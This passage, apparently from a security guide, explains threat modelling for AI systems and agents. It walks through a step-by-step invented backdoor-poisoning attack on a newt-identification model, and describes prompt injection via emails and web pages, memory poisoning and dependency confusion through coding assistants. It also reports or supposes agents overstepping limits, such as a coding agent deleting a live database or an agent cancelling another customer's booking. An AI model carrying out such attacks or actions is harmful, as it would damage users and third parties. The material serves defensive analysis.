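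These results show that the methods can identify plausible problems without detailed knowledge of the model, but not that the lists were complete or that an experienced team would have done worse without the methods. The researchers, none of whom had ten years' experience in safety engineering, checked their findings against published work and acknowledged that predictions of failures that haven't happened are hard to validate.

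*From Silos to Systems* tested how well STPA works on other kinds of AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that its steps still worked but needed some changes. Analysts had to consider losses such as those of privacy and creativity, as well as injury. They also had to allow for changing roles. For example, the sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but if a hospital requires them to follow it, the software in effect controls the doctors. Finally, analysts had to account for AI systems' changing abilities, because traditional STPA usually deals with machines whose capabilities are fixed.

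More recently, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) extended STPA to the most capable AI models. Mylius applied the method to a published scenario and found that it can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

The people who would have to use these methods were interested but wary. In the 2022 interviews, Rismani and colleagues introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA. Participants liked the structure, and several liked that STPA begins with stakeholders and losses. They doubted they could divide a large model into separate functions, or draw a control structure for a product with no fixed use. One researcher reported often being unable to tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely, which is a serious problem for a method that multiplies likelihood scores.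 Some also thought companies would first have to change their incentives, which reward product teams for launches. These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, so they are better evidence about the obstacles to adoption than about the methods themselves.

### Should attacks and accidents belong to one exercise?

Engineers in many fields have treated accidents and attacks separately. They usually define safety as keeping a system from harming the world around it, and security as keeping hostile people from harming the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defends a similar division for AI, arguing that unintended failures and deliberate attacks are different problems that need different tools.

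The best argument for this is that analysts can often estimate accident rates from past data, whereas an attacker who finds a one-in-a-million failure can trigger it every time (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*). Suppose a rare payslip layout makes the lender's software read an income as four times too high, and one genuine payslip in 10,000 has this layout. With 20,000 applications a year, the lender can expect two such errors annually. A dishonest broker who discovers the layout could send in 200 applications and get 200 errors. An FMEA score based on past records would not account for this attack.

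The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about whether anything has gone wrong. When researchers showed that they could bypass chatbots' safety training with prompts, critics replied that the resulting bomb instructions were too naive to be dangerous. Qi and colleagues point out that a security analyst would still count the bypass as a failure, because the same weakness will matter more in a more capable model.

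Despite these differences, Qi and colleagues want risk management to cover both safety and security. An attack on a system is often the first step towards harm to people outside it, and confusion over terms can leave gaps. If researchers ask for rules on "AI safety" and mean to include attacks, officials who use the term more narrowly may write rules that leave attacks out. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) adds the example of an emergency maintenance password, a safety measure that can give attackers a way in. It also mentions joint methods, including STPA-Sec and FMVEA, which extend STPA and FMEA to security.

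Neither side wants to ignore accidents or attacks, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. The case for a single search seems stronger, because the accidental misreading and the broker's fraud come from the same flaw in the same software, and two separate teams would have to draw the same diagram and interview the same officers to find it. But the team should make two estimates for each flaw, one of how often it will cause harm by accident and one of what somebody could do with it on purpose. It should also test controls against both accidents and attacks. Qi and colleagues note that filters which attackers can easily defeat may still prevent a good deal of accidental harm.

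A single search for both attacks and accidents also covers people who aren't quite attackers but whose actions aren't quite accidents. Qi and colleagues mention casual users who feed a system provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun. If separate teams handled attacks and accidents, each could assume that the other was dealing with these users.

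## How are threats and vulnerabilities found for each asset?

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe two ways a team with a list of assets can look for threats. In a top-down search, the team takes a published attack and asks whether anyone could carry it out on this system. In a bottom-up search, it takes each asset, works out what different people could do to it, and then looks for the attacks this would allow. They prefer the bottom-up search, though they expect teams to do best with both.

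An invented example will help to compare them. A conservation charity in England runs a website where anyone can upload a photo of a newt and a model names the species. Each winter the charity retrains the model on that year's photos, after a volunteer has checked the species name on each one. Ecologists who survey ponds use the website to check their photos. The law protects great crested newts, so finding them can delay building work. A landowner who wants to build beside his pond would like the model to mistake the great crested newts in it for smooth newts, which are common.

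### Searching from a catalogue of attacks

The best-known catalogue of attacks on AI is probably ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE. It divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. In a top-down search, the analyst follows an attack from its first step, such as reconnaissance, to its last, and looks for a vulnerability that would allow each step. The attack is in scope if the system has a vulnerability for every step.

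One ATLAS entry covers objects that confuse a model or its sensors. The copy kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, lists examples such as printed stickers, T-shirts, disguises and laser pointers. The recruitment firm could rule this entry out because its model reads only text, but the charity can't, because the landowner could put such an object beside his pond.

ENISA's list of 74 threats is better for breadth. Three of its eight categories cover deliberate acts: nefarious activity, eavesdropping or hijacking, and physical attacks. The others are unintentional damage, failures, outages, disasters and legal action. Each entry describes the threat, the security properties it may damage and the assets it affects. But the entry for data poisoning lists processes, tools and models as the affected assets, not data, so a team that looked up only the threats to its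 data would miss data poisoning. The list also dates from 2020, before researchers had named prompt injection.

The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, whose 2025 edition treats predictive and generative AI separately. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it is useful for finding out what an attack requires. The OWASP AI Exchange, an online guide from a software security non-profit, pairs threats with controls, which suits a team looking for possible remedies to a threat. OWASP also has separate lists for agents.

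*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, breaks a threat down into an asset, a threat agent and the agent's harmful action on the asset. Written this way, "the landowner adds misleading photos to the training data" is a threat the charity can investigate, while "data poisoning" is only a heading. ETSI also points out that a simple tree of threat types doesn't represent attacks that combine several types well. For instance, an impostor may first have to intercept somebody's data, but a tree that puts impersonation and interception on separate branches doesn't show that one leads to the other.

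### Who might attack?

A team can use ENISA's list of threat actors to help fill in the agent. The list includes cybercriminals, who mostly want money, and states, which want intelligence or a way to harm another country. Terrorists might take over driverless cars to use as weapons. Hacktivists might break into an AI system to show that they can, and competitors might attack a rival to gain market share. Insiders may steal or sabotage a dataset, or corrupt it by accident. The list also includes "script kiddies", unskilled people who run attack programs others have written. ENISA does not rank these groups by likelihood.

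The landowner doesn't fit any of them well. ENISA's list covers people who would attack "using cyber means", but he may need nothing more technical than a phone and some garden pegs. A team should therefore go back to its stakeholder map and ask who would gain if the model were wrong about a particular case. It should also hesitate to rule people out for lack of skill, since ENISA expected AI services to put such systems within reach of less technical attackers.

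### Keeping up with the catalogues

ATLAS had 30 techniques in MITRE's change log *October 2021* (2021) and 66 in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A later edition has 84, according to *MITRE / ATLAS*, a summary by the company LatticeFlow. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. ATLAS has grown partly because agents gave attackers new things to do and partly because MITRE divided techniques more finely.

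A team working top-down has to check each new entry against the whole system. At two hours per entry, one person would need 21 working days to check 84 techniques, not counting sub-techniques. Many teams will need to start with a selection of the techniques.

Since September 2025, MITRE has marked ATLAS techniques by the strength of the evidence that they work, so the list can be filtered. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" that a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Starting with the realized techniques is reasonable, but the labels describe evidence from other people's systems. A technique marked only "feasible" may be very easy to use against the charity, because anyone with a photo can add to its training data.

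Checking ATLAS alone isn't enough either, because the charity still needs ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, for its web server and passwords. ATLAS grew out of ATT&CK, which supplied 14 of the 16 tactics that ATLAS had in 2021. The two now overlap more, because ATT&CK's October 2026 release adds techniques that involve AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

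### Nine capabilities over an asset

In the bottom-up search, the team starts by analysing its own system. Security analysts usually record whether a vulnerability threatens an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide confidentiality into four ways of reading an asset and integrity into four ways of writing to it. They keep availability as a single capability, which is withholding the asset.

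| Capability | What an adversary can do | Example at the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | A thief copies the model file |
| Partially inspect | Read some of it | A volunteer sees the photos she checks |
| Indirectly inspect | Learn about it from its effects | A rival studies the website's answers to learn about the model |
| Monitor | Watch activity around it without reading it | An internet provider sees when someone uploads a file |
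| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part in any way | An intruder replaces the model file |
| Make limited changes | Change only some of it, or only in certain ways | A volunteer alters species names |
| Influence | Affect it through another asset | Someone who alters the training data affects the model |
| Contribute | Add to it without reading the rest | Anyone uploads photos |
| Withhold | Stop others from using it | A flood of requests takes the website down |

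Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call the "Contribute" capability "uniquely prevalent, and devastating, for AI". It would be a fairly minor worry in many older systems, but a photo added to an AI model's training data can change how the model classifies everyone else's photos, and a sentence added to a prompt can change what a language model does with the rest of the prompt. The capability is also easy to get because many AI systems depend on material from strangers, so an adversary may not need a password or a break-in.

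A strong capability usually brings weaker ones with it:

- Someone who can make arbitrary changes has every other capability except monitoring. He can withhold the asset by deleting it.
- Someone who can make limited changes can also influence the asset, contribute to it, and inspect it partially or indirectly.
- Someone who can inspect the asset can also inspect it partially or indirectly.
- Someone who can partially inspect or influence the asset can indirectly inspect it.
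- Someone who can contribute can influence or indirectly inspect the asset, but only as far as his own data goes.

These rules are deliberately cautious. They will produce some false alarms, but they make the team less likely to forget a capability. For example, some systems let a user overwrite a file they can't open, so the power to change something doesn't always include the power to read it. The team can remove a capability from the list if it has a reason to.

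An adversary can also use one capability to gain another. For example, an adversary who can time a model's responses can work out its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) if particular timings correspond to particular architectures. Programmers can block this by making the timing independent of what they want to hide.

### The adversary footprint

The next step is to build the adversary footprint, the list of all the capabilities that adversaries could gain over the system's assets. The team works as follows:

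1. Take each stage of the system's life and list the AI assets present, using the eight asset types.
2. For each asset, find the points in the existing security analysis where somebody could reach it.
3. At each point, decide which capabilities different adversaries would gain, such as an employee or a stranger on the internet.
4. For consumed assets, add the capabilities that the team has assumed somebody may already have had.
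5. Combine the results into one list.

People who know little about AI can do much of this work. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of a hardware specialist who finds that a fault in a chip would let someone briefly alter a model's weights while the model runs. She doesn't need to know which AI attacks this makes possible, because she can record the capability and the team can look up the attacks that require it.

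Part of the charity's footprint might look like this.

| Adversary | Asset | Strongest capability | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member of the public | Training data | Contribute | The charity retrains on uploaded photos |
| Any member of the public | Inputs (own photos) | Make arbitrary changes | People choose what they upload |
| Any member of the public | Outputs | Partially inspect | People see the species named for their own photos |
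| Landowner | Inputs (ecologists' photos) | Make limited changes | He can put objects around his pond |
| Volunteer | Training data | Make limited changes | She can change species names |
| Backup company | Encrypted file of users' addresses | Inspect | It stores the file |
| Key company | Key to that file | Inspect | It stores the key |

The volunteer's row covers mistakes as well as deliberate harm, since a tired volunteer can mislabel photos. The footprint has no row for a flood or a failed disk, because neither involves an adversary. The team still needs ENISA's categories or the methods from safety engineering to find threats like these.

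### Matching a backdoor attack

The team then needs a list of attacks, each broken down into the least an adversary must be able to do. An attack is in scope if

for every requirement *r*, the footprint contains a capability *c* that is the same as *r* or stronger, over the same asset.

A backdoor attack, like the bogus college owner's, requires an adversary to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the inputs. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues arrive at "contribute" by comparing ways of planting a trigger. An attacker could change genuine examples by publishing a doctored dataset, or by altering examples in storage or during training. He could also submit ordinary-looking examples of his own to a system that collects data, which only requires him to contribute. If the charity's list had given the requirement as "make limited changes", the landowner would not have met it,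 because he can't alter other people's photos.

He could carry out the attack like this:

1. He uploads 80 photos of real smooth newts, each with a blue peg in the picture. The species names are right, so the volunteer approves them.
2. The charity retrains the model. Blue pegs appear only beside smooth newts, so the model may learn to treat a peg as a sign of one.
3. He puts blue pegs around his pond.
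4. An ecologist photographs a great crested newt with a peg in view, and the model calls it a smooth newt.

The attack is in scope because the public can contribute to the training data, which meets one requirement, and the landowner can make limited changes to the ecologists' photos, which meets the other. The team also records every other row that would meet either requirement. For example, the volunteer can make limited changes to the training data, which implies that she can contribute to it. The attack would therefore still be possible if the team blocked uploads from the public.

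An attack must meet every requirement to succeed. In an example from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, an advertiser plants a trigger so that a filter will pass extremist adverts. The attack fails if the advertiser can't afford the advertising space, however well he has poisoned the data.

### An attack that falls out of scope

An attacker can also fool the model by changing a photo slightly, checking whether the model's confidence in the right species has dropped, keeping the changes that lower it, and repeating. The attacker must be able to make limited changes to the inputs and inspect output details, the asset type that includes confidence scores. The charity's footprint includes no capability over output details, so the attack is out of scope.

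Under this method, the team also explains which requirement is unmet. The charity might write: "The server discards the confidence score once it has chosen a species, so nobody can read it. Check again if the website starts to show or log scores." A developer who later wants to display "87% certain" beside each answer will know that doing so brings the attack back into scope.

The explanation covers only this version of the attack. An adversary can also search by trial and error using only the species names, though he will usually need more attempts. Any member of the public can carry out that version, so it belongs in scope. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that researchers often publish a variant with weaker requirements as a new attack, so the list should have a separate entry for each variant.

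This shows the main advantage over a top-down search. When a new attack appears, the charity compares the attack's requirements with a list it already has instead of examining the website again. It can also reuse the list of attacks for another product. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues report that they have automated the matching and are still building the list of attacks.

### Where the matching rule goes wrong

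The charity encrypts its users' addresses and keeps the encrypted file with one company and the key with another, so that neither company can read the addresses. An adversary needs to inspect both the file and the key to read them. The footprint contains both capabilities, so the rule puts the theft in scope despite the separation.

The fault lies in the order of two phrases. The rule tests whether

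for every requirement, there is an adversary who meets it,

but the charity needs to know whether

there is an adversary who meets every requirement.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise teams to distinguish between adversaries with different access. But their published procedure records only the asset and the capability, so at the matching step the team can no longer tell which adversary has which capability.

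The team can fix this by keeping a separate footprint for each adversary and matching attacks against each footprint. Every footprint must include whatever the general public can do. If the charity listed uploads only under "public" and pegs only under "landowner", the backdoor attack would wrongly be left out of scope. The team should also consider adversaries who might work together, or an intruder who could break into two companies. The charity's five adversaries make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, few enough to check by hand. The team would then record the address theft as possible only if the two companies colluded or someone broke into both.

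The rule also doesn't account for timing or quantity. The landowner has to upload enough photos before the winter retraining. If the charity limited each person to three photos a year, he could still contribute and the attack would still be in scope, but he would probably need dozens of helpers or false accounts.

A more serious problem is that the answer can depend on how the team sets the boundaries of an asset. Suppose the recruitment firm used a language model whose prompt contained the firm's instructions followed by the CV. The applicant has full control of the CV but can't see or change the instructions, so under the method's treatment of components he can only "contribute" to the input as a whole. A backdoor attack requires the stronger capability of making limited changes to the input, so the rule would exclude it as out of scope, even though a trigger phrase in the CV could still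 work. The firm could avoid this error by treating the CV as a separate asset, or by lowering the requirement to "contribute" for models whose input combines several texts.

### The document-retrieval case

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their approach to a system that answers questions using a company's documents, emails, chats and technical databases. Software converts the text into vectors (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and stores them in a database. The system retrieves passages from this database for the language model's prompt. Guard programs check the text before it goes into the prompt and again after the model answers.

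The case is a weak test of the method, because it mostly uses the older terms "read", "write" and "execute" instead of the nine capabilities. "Execute" stands for jailbreaking the model and isn't one of the nine. "Contribute" appears only for the stage that processes and stores the text. The case includes no footprint for each adversary and no list of attacks to match against a footprint.

The requirements for a jailbreak are the ability to write the query, bypass the guard and receive the unfiltered output. These also come close to assuming the answer, because the analysis was supposed to find out whether anyone can bypass the guard. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude that the database and source documents are strongly protected and that clever prompts could potentially get past the guard. That is plausible, but they report no tests of it.

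Applying the nine capabilities would have changed the analysis of the emails. The case lists "read" and "write" as the dangers to the source material, with access controls among the defences. But a stranger can contribute to that material by emailing an employee, even though he can't read or alter the other emails, and access controls don't stop him from sending one. If the system later retrieves his message, he has an opening for prompt injection. The case mentions fake data and prompt injection elsewhere but doesn't trace either back to the inbox.

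### Attacks that nobody has published

The searches for threats and vulnerabilities both depend on a list of known attacks, so even a careful team can miss attacks that are not on it. In 2020, for example, ENISA's catalogue had no entry for prompt injection, in which text takes control of a language model.

The bottom-up search has an advantage here because the footprint records what people can do even if no known attack uses it. That 2020 team would have written down that strangers could contribute to the model's input. It could then have asked what the worst contribution might be, before anyone had named the attack. After matching, a team should review the capabilities that matched nothing, starting with those that strangers hold over important assets. It may remove some of them anyway. For example, if the charity has no use for photos from people without accounts, it can stop accepting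 them.

This is only a partial answer, because the team can't list a capability it doesn't know exists. Before researchers showed that models retain traces of their training data, few analysts would have written that a model's users could indirectly inspect that data.

### Confirming a vulnerability

Matching shows that an attack is possible in theory. The team still has to find out whether it works on this system, which is the step ENISA left for later.

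The most direct way is to try the attack on a copy. The charity could train one model on its ordinary photos and another on the same photos plus 80 pictures of smooth newts with blue pegs. It would then test both models on 200 new photos of great crested newts, and on photos of the same newts with a blue peg beside them. The figures below are invented and show the share of photos that each model misclassified as smooth newts.

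| Training data | No peg in the test photo | Peg in the test photo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos | 5% | 8% |
| Ordinary photos plus the 80 | 5% | 60% |

The team needs all four figures. A peg raises even the ordinary model's error rate by 3 percentage points. When the training data includes the 80 planted photos, a peg raises the error rate by 55 points, so the photos account for about 52 of those points. The "no peg" column is the same for both models, so a routine accuracy test would have found nothing wrong.

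Training is partly random, so the charity should repeat the experiment a few times. It should also try 10, 20 and 40 photos to see how few are enough, and mix the pictures into a volunteer's normal work to see whether she notices them. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because an attack that seldom works may need more attempts.

A test like this checks one suspected weakness. In red teaming, people play the attacker and look for their own way to reach a goal, such as getting the website to misidentify a great crested newt. They can find combinations of weaknesses that the analysts missed. For example, a tester might find that she can sign up as a volunteer under a false name and approve her own photos.

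Threat emulation lies between the two, because testers copy techniques that real attackers use. Cunningham and Dotter describe work at MITRE on guidance and scripted attacks for AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. A team can choose which model to attack, and MITRE plans to release the code publicly. The scripts should make tests easier to repeat whenever a model changes. But a script can only repeat attacks that somebody has already written down, so it doesn't replace a human tester who pursues a goal and devises new attacks.

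Past incidents can help a team decide what to test. ATLAS had 33 case studies in September 2025, and Cunningham and Dotter count more than 20 new case studies from the project they describe. MITRE has also begun to publish rapid reports on major incidents. An incident elsewhere shows that an attack can work under certain conditions, so the team should list those conditions and check whether each one holds for its own system. The team should also look through its own records. The charity, for example, might already have a batch of photos from one account with the same odd object in every picture.

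### Recording what the team has found

Security specialists have a well-established system for recording flaws in ordinary software. Each publicly known flaw can receive a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. The related Common Weakness Enumeration classifies the types of mistake that cause such flaws, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe the flaws are.

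This works well enough when the fault is in an AI product's code. *MITRE Corporation*, an unsigned web page and so a weak source, lists a February 2026 investigation of the AI agent OpenClaw under both a CVE number and an ATLAS case study. Someone who runs OpenClaw can look up the CVE to find out whether their version has the flaw, while an analyst with a different product can use the case study to see how the attack worked.

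The charity's backdoor problem fits neither very well, because it comes from training on strangers' photos, not from a mistake in a product that other people have installed. No software update would remove it, and its severity depends on how many photos somebody plants. The charity will have to record it in its own register, in enough detail for another person to repeat the test.

| Field | Entry |
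|---|---|
| Threat | The landowner adds misleading photos to the training data |
| Capabilities | Contribute to the training data; make limited changes to ecologists' photos |
| Vulnerability | The charity trains on public uploads, and volunteers check only the species name |
| Who could lose | Ecologists, the charity, and people who want the newts protected |
| Evidence | 80 photos raised errors from 8% to 60% when a peg was in view |
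| Conditions | Copy of this year's model; 200 test photos |
| Not tested | Fewer than 80 photos; other objects; photos from several accounts |
| Test again | After each winter's retraining, or if the rules on uploads change |

The entry also needs the model's version and the date of the test, because next winter's model will have been trained on different photos. The charity should also consider who can read the register, because an entry this detailed would save the landowner most of the work of designing his attack.

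## What changes when the system is an agent?

The charity's newt model does harm only when somebody relies on its answer, whereas an agent can do harm directly through its actions. A team can still use the stakeholder map, the asset list and the search by capabilities, but all three need new entries.

Suppose the travel company replaces its chatbot with an agent that rearranges trips after a cancelled flight. The agent reads the customer's message, searches hotels' websites, books a room through a hotel's booking system, pays refunds of up to £500, emails the customer and keeps notes for next time.

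### New assets

To use other people's systems, the agent needs credentials such as access tokens, codes that prove the holder is allowed to use a system. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, points out that agents often work under "non-human identities", accounts that belong to a program instead of a person. These accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a person logging in and out. A thief who copies the token can use the booking systems directly, so rules about what the agent may do in conversation won't stop him.

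Credentials can also pass from one agent to another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by a co-leader of OWASP's work on agents, gives the example of a coding assistant with extensive powers over a company's stored code. The assistant hands a task, along with its own token, to a second agent that should have fewer powers. Anyone who can give instructions to the second agent can then delete a private project. An asset list that recorded the token under the first agent would now be out of date.

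Memory is another new asset. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until it records charter flights as free. In another, several customer service agents share their notes, so one false refund policy misleads them all. The charity's volunteer at least looked at each photo before the winter retraining, but a false note can affect the next customer without retraining. Sotiropoulos observes that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of further training, which moves the risk from a controlled process into daily use. Even without an attacker, an agent can save its own mistake and later treat it as fact.

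The team should list each tool permission with its limits. OWASP describes an attacker who gets a booking agent to reserve 500 seats instead of one. The agent was allowed to reserve seats, so a list that recorded only "can make bookings" would not reveal the problem. The list should also cover how often the agent may act and whether anyone can undo its actions.

The model reads each tool's description to decide when to use the tool, so whoever writes the description can add to the model's input. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Another firm may run the tool, in which case the description is a consumed asset, and its owner may be able to change it after the travel company has checked it.

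OWASP also warns that attackers can overwhelm the people who supervise an agent. If a clerk at the travel company has to approve 400 bookings in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each. An attacker who triggers another 400 requests cuts that to 36 seconds. Because an attacker can use up her attention, it is worth listing as an asset.

### New stakeholders, and three roles for the model

The recruitment firm found its less obvious stakeholders by asking whom the model's outputs judged or described. For an agent, the team also has to ask whose systems the agent can reach. The travel agent can affect hotels and guests who can't get a room because the agent booked too many. If it can open any web page and fill in forms, it can affect the owner of almost any website.

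The people an agent could affect may have no contract with the company and may not know the agent exists. The team can't identify them from the task description, which covers only what the agent is supposed to do, so it should work from the agent's credentials and network access instead. The team can't name every website owner, but it can enter them as a group and record what the agent could do to them.

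The model itself needs more than one entry. It is an asset that somebody could steal or alter. It is also a route for an attacker, as when text on a hotel's page causes it to pay a refund. It can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, if it is told to find a room no matter what, it might cancel another customer's booking to free one. The model therefore counts as a threat actor, whether or not it has anything like intentions, because a threat actor can be a system that causes harm by accident.

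An OWASP guide has a category for agents that take harmful actions to reach a goal. One part of the guide defines this as happening without direct malicious input, while another describes attackers exploiting it. The team should consider both cases because they call for different evidence. It can study an attack by tracing what text reaches the model, but to find out what the model does without an attack, the team has to watch it work on ordinary tasks.

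### What a fixed diagram leaves out

In the diagram of the booking website, each arrow showed something programmers had written the server to do. When an agent chooses its own steps, an arrow can show only what the agent is able to do. OWASP notes that agents vary in how much of this freedom they have. Some follow steps fixed in code, and an ordinary diagram suits them. Others decide every step from the conversation, so nobody can draw their path in advance. An agent with five tools and a six-step task has 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sequences, and it may choose a different one the next time it receives the same request.

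An agent can cause harm through an unexpected sequence of actions even if each action is permitted. OWASP gives the example of an agent that retrieves sensitive data with one tool and then includes it in a reply to a user. The access checks on each tool could work correctly and still not prevent this.

The team can avoid listing sequences by drawing everything the agent can reach, whether or not it is supposed to, and then pairing each source of information with each action. The travel agent has four sources (customers' messages, hotel pages, booking records and its own notes) and four actions (book, refund, email and write a note), which makes 16 pairs. For each pair, the team asks whether text from the source could trigger the action and whether the action could send out information from the source.

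The pair "hotel page, refund" reveals the attack already found on the chatbot, and "booking records, email" reveals a possible leak. "Hotel page, write a note" is easier to miss, because the page could plant a false rule that the agent applies to somebody else next week. Checking pairs won't uncover every longer chain, but it is a manageable start. It also fits Shostack's view that the data-flow diagram needs no extension, provided that everyone reads the arrows as possible flows.

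### The coding assistant

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues analyse a coding assistant that writes programs in Rust, builds them, corrects errors and saves the results. It can change a project's files and run build commands, and it may have credentials for the company's private store of packages, which are ready-made code that programs can include. Building a program fetches the packages on the project's list.

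They mainly consider dependency confusion, an attack in which the build fetches an attacker's package from a public registry instead of the company's own package of the same name. The attacker's code then runs with the privileges of the genuine package. The table breaks this exposure into its parts.

| Asset | Relevant access | Why it looks acceptable alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's input | The attacker can add a request | A request changes nothing by itself |
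| Project's package list | The assistant can edit it | Nothing on the list runs until a build |
| Build command | The assistant can run it | It normally fetches packages the company chose |
| Names of internal packages | The attacker knows one | A name gives no access |
| Public package store | Anyone can publish there | Nobody at the company has asked for the stranger's package |

A reviewer who considered each row separately could reasonably accept all five. The exposure arises mainly because the assistant can both change the list and build from it, and an attacker can influence what it does. A human programmer may have the same two permissions and can make the same mistake, but the assistant may act on a stranger's text without anyone reviewing the change before the build.

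Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sort the assistant's assets into six groups, which form 57 combinations of two or more (2⁶ − 6 − 1). A patient team could check these by hand. Twelve groups would form 4,083, so a team assessing a larger agent needs software or a way to choose which combinations to examine.

The example also exposes a problem with matching capabilities to attacks. The stated requirements include write access to the package list, but the attacker never has write access. The assistant does, and the attacker can only contribute to its input. A team that kept a separate footprint for each adversary would therefore rule the attack out. It needs another rule:

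if a person can contribute to an agent's input, and the agent can change an asset, then that person can influence the asset.

The team should also treat influence over the agent, rather than write access, as enough for the attack. This will produce false alarms, because the agent may refuse the attacker's request or a check may block it, but the team can remove them once it has evidence that the attack would fail.

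Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues sketch a second attack involving a debugger, a tool for examining a program while it runs. An assistant that writes code has good reason to use one, but a running program's memory may contain encryption keys, and the assistant can both write the program and inspect it. As in the document-retrieval case, they report no tests and make little use of their nine capabilities. The example shows why combinations matter, but not that their method finds more of them than another would.

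### MAESTRO

Several groups have published methods specifically for agents. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced MAESTRO through the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The analyst divides the system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models, the models on which the agent runs.
2. Data operations, including databases and retrieval.
3. Agent frameworks, the software toolkits for building agents.
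4. Deployment and infrastructure, such as cloud servers.
5. Evaluation and observability, meaning tests and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other agents.

The analyst then goes through a list of threats for each layer and looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and adds false data to the agent's data store, which corrupts the next update of the model. Next, the analyst estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat. The last two steps are to plan controls, then put them in place and monitor the system.

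The layers help a team remember parts that its own staff don't manage. The seven lists contain 50 threats, including several that other lists tend to omit, such as false reviews that promote a malicious agent. But none of the lists includes prompt injection by name. It appears only in a later section, as a threat to loosely constrained conversational agents. Huang also gives little help with the search across layers, offering five general types of threat to look for among the 21 possible pairs of layers.

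Huang reports no trial of the method. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, applied it to a prototype agent for monitoring computer networks. This is evidence that people can apply the layers to a working system, but a single application can't establish that people find more threats with them than with a shorter list. Adoption may also be slow. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, wrote a year after the launch that companies were running agents in production without threat models suited to them.

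The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review in June 2026. It has ten layers in three domains, with cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity. The added attention to identity suits agents that hold credentials. However, ten layers make 45 pairs, so the most difficult part of the analysis, examining how layers interact, has more than doubled.

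### OWASP's guide and Top 10

OWASP's guide recommends that teams consider a method such as MAESTRO but doesn't follow one itself, because methods can deter newcomers. Instead, the analyst compares the system with a standard diagram of an agent and answers six questions. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats, and the groups contain 17 threats in all. For the travel agent, the answers would lead to 14 of them.

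| Question, shortened | Travel agent | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it choose its own steps? | Yes | 3 | An attacker changes its goal |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Yes | 2 | False notes |
| Does it act through tools or outside systems? | Yes | 6 | Misuse of a permitted tool |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Yes | 1 | Somebody poses as the agent |
| Does it need people to do its job? | Yes | 2 | Too many requests for approval |
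| Does it rely on several agents? | No | 3 | False messages between agents |

The guide is easier to use than MAESTRO, and a small team could probably finish a first pass in an afternoon. But a team that answers "no" to a question can miss a threat. The guide puts manipulation of users under the fifth question, so a team whose agent needs no human help might not consider that threat, even though the agent could still mislead every customer it emails. None of the questions covers who owns the outside systems. The guide draws on earlier research and industry lists, and illustrates its threats with scenarios, many of them hypothetical. It doesn't report a comparison with other methods.

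OWASP (2025) also published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with help from more than 100 contributors. Its ten risks are:

- hijacked goals
- misused tools
- abused identities and privileges
- compromised suppliers
- unexpected code execution
- poisoned memory
- insecure messages between agents
- cascading failures
- misplaced human trust
- rogue agents

The analyst checks which of the ten risks apply. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* recommends doing this before deploying an agent, and stresses that one risk can lead to another, as when a hijacked goal leads to a misused tool. A team that checks each risk separately could miss such chains, as the coding assistant example shows.

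The list is based on both expert judgement and incidents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announced it with the claim that "These are not theoretical risks". The announcement names an incident for six of the ten risks, but none for abused privileges, insecure messages, cascading failures or misplaced trust. These four may be just as serious, but the announcement gives less evidence for them.

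OWASP's announcement and guide also classify the same incidents differently. In one incident, somebody planted a destructive instruction in the public code of Amazon's coding assistant, Q. The announcement lists this as an example of tool misuse, while the guide calls it a supply chain attack and adds that the instruction failed to work as intended. In another, a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a live database. The announcement classifies this as a rogue agent, while the guide classifies it as a supply chain problem, with causes that include poor separation between test and live systems. A team that saw only the "rogue agent" label might investigate the model without fixing that separation.

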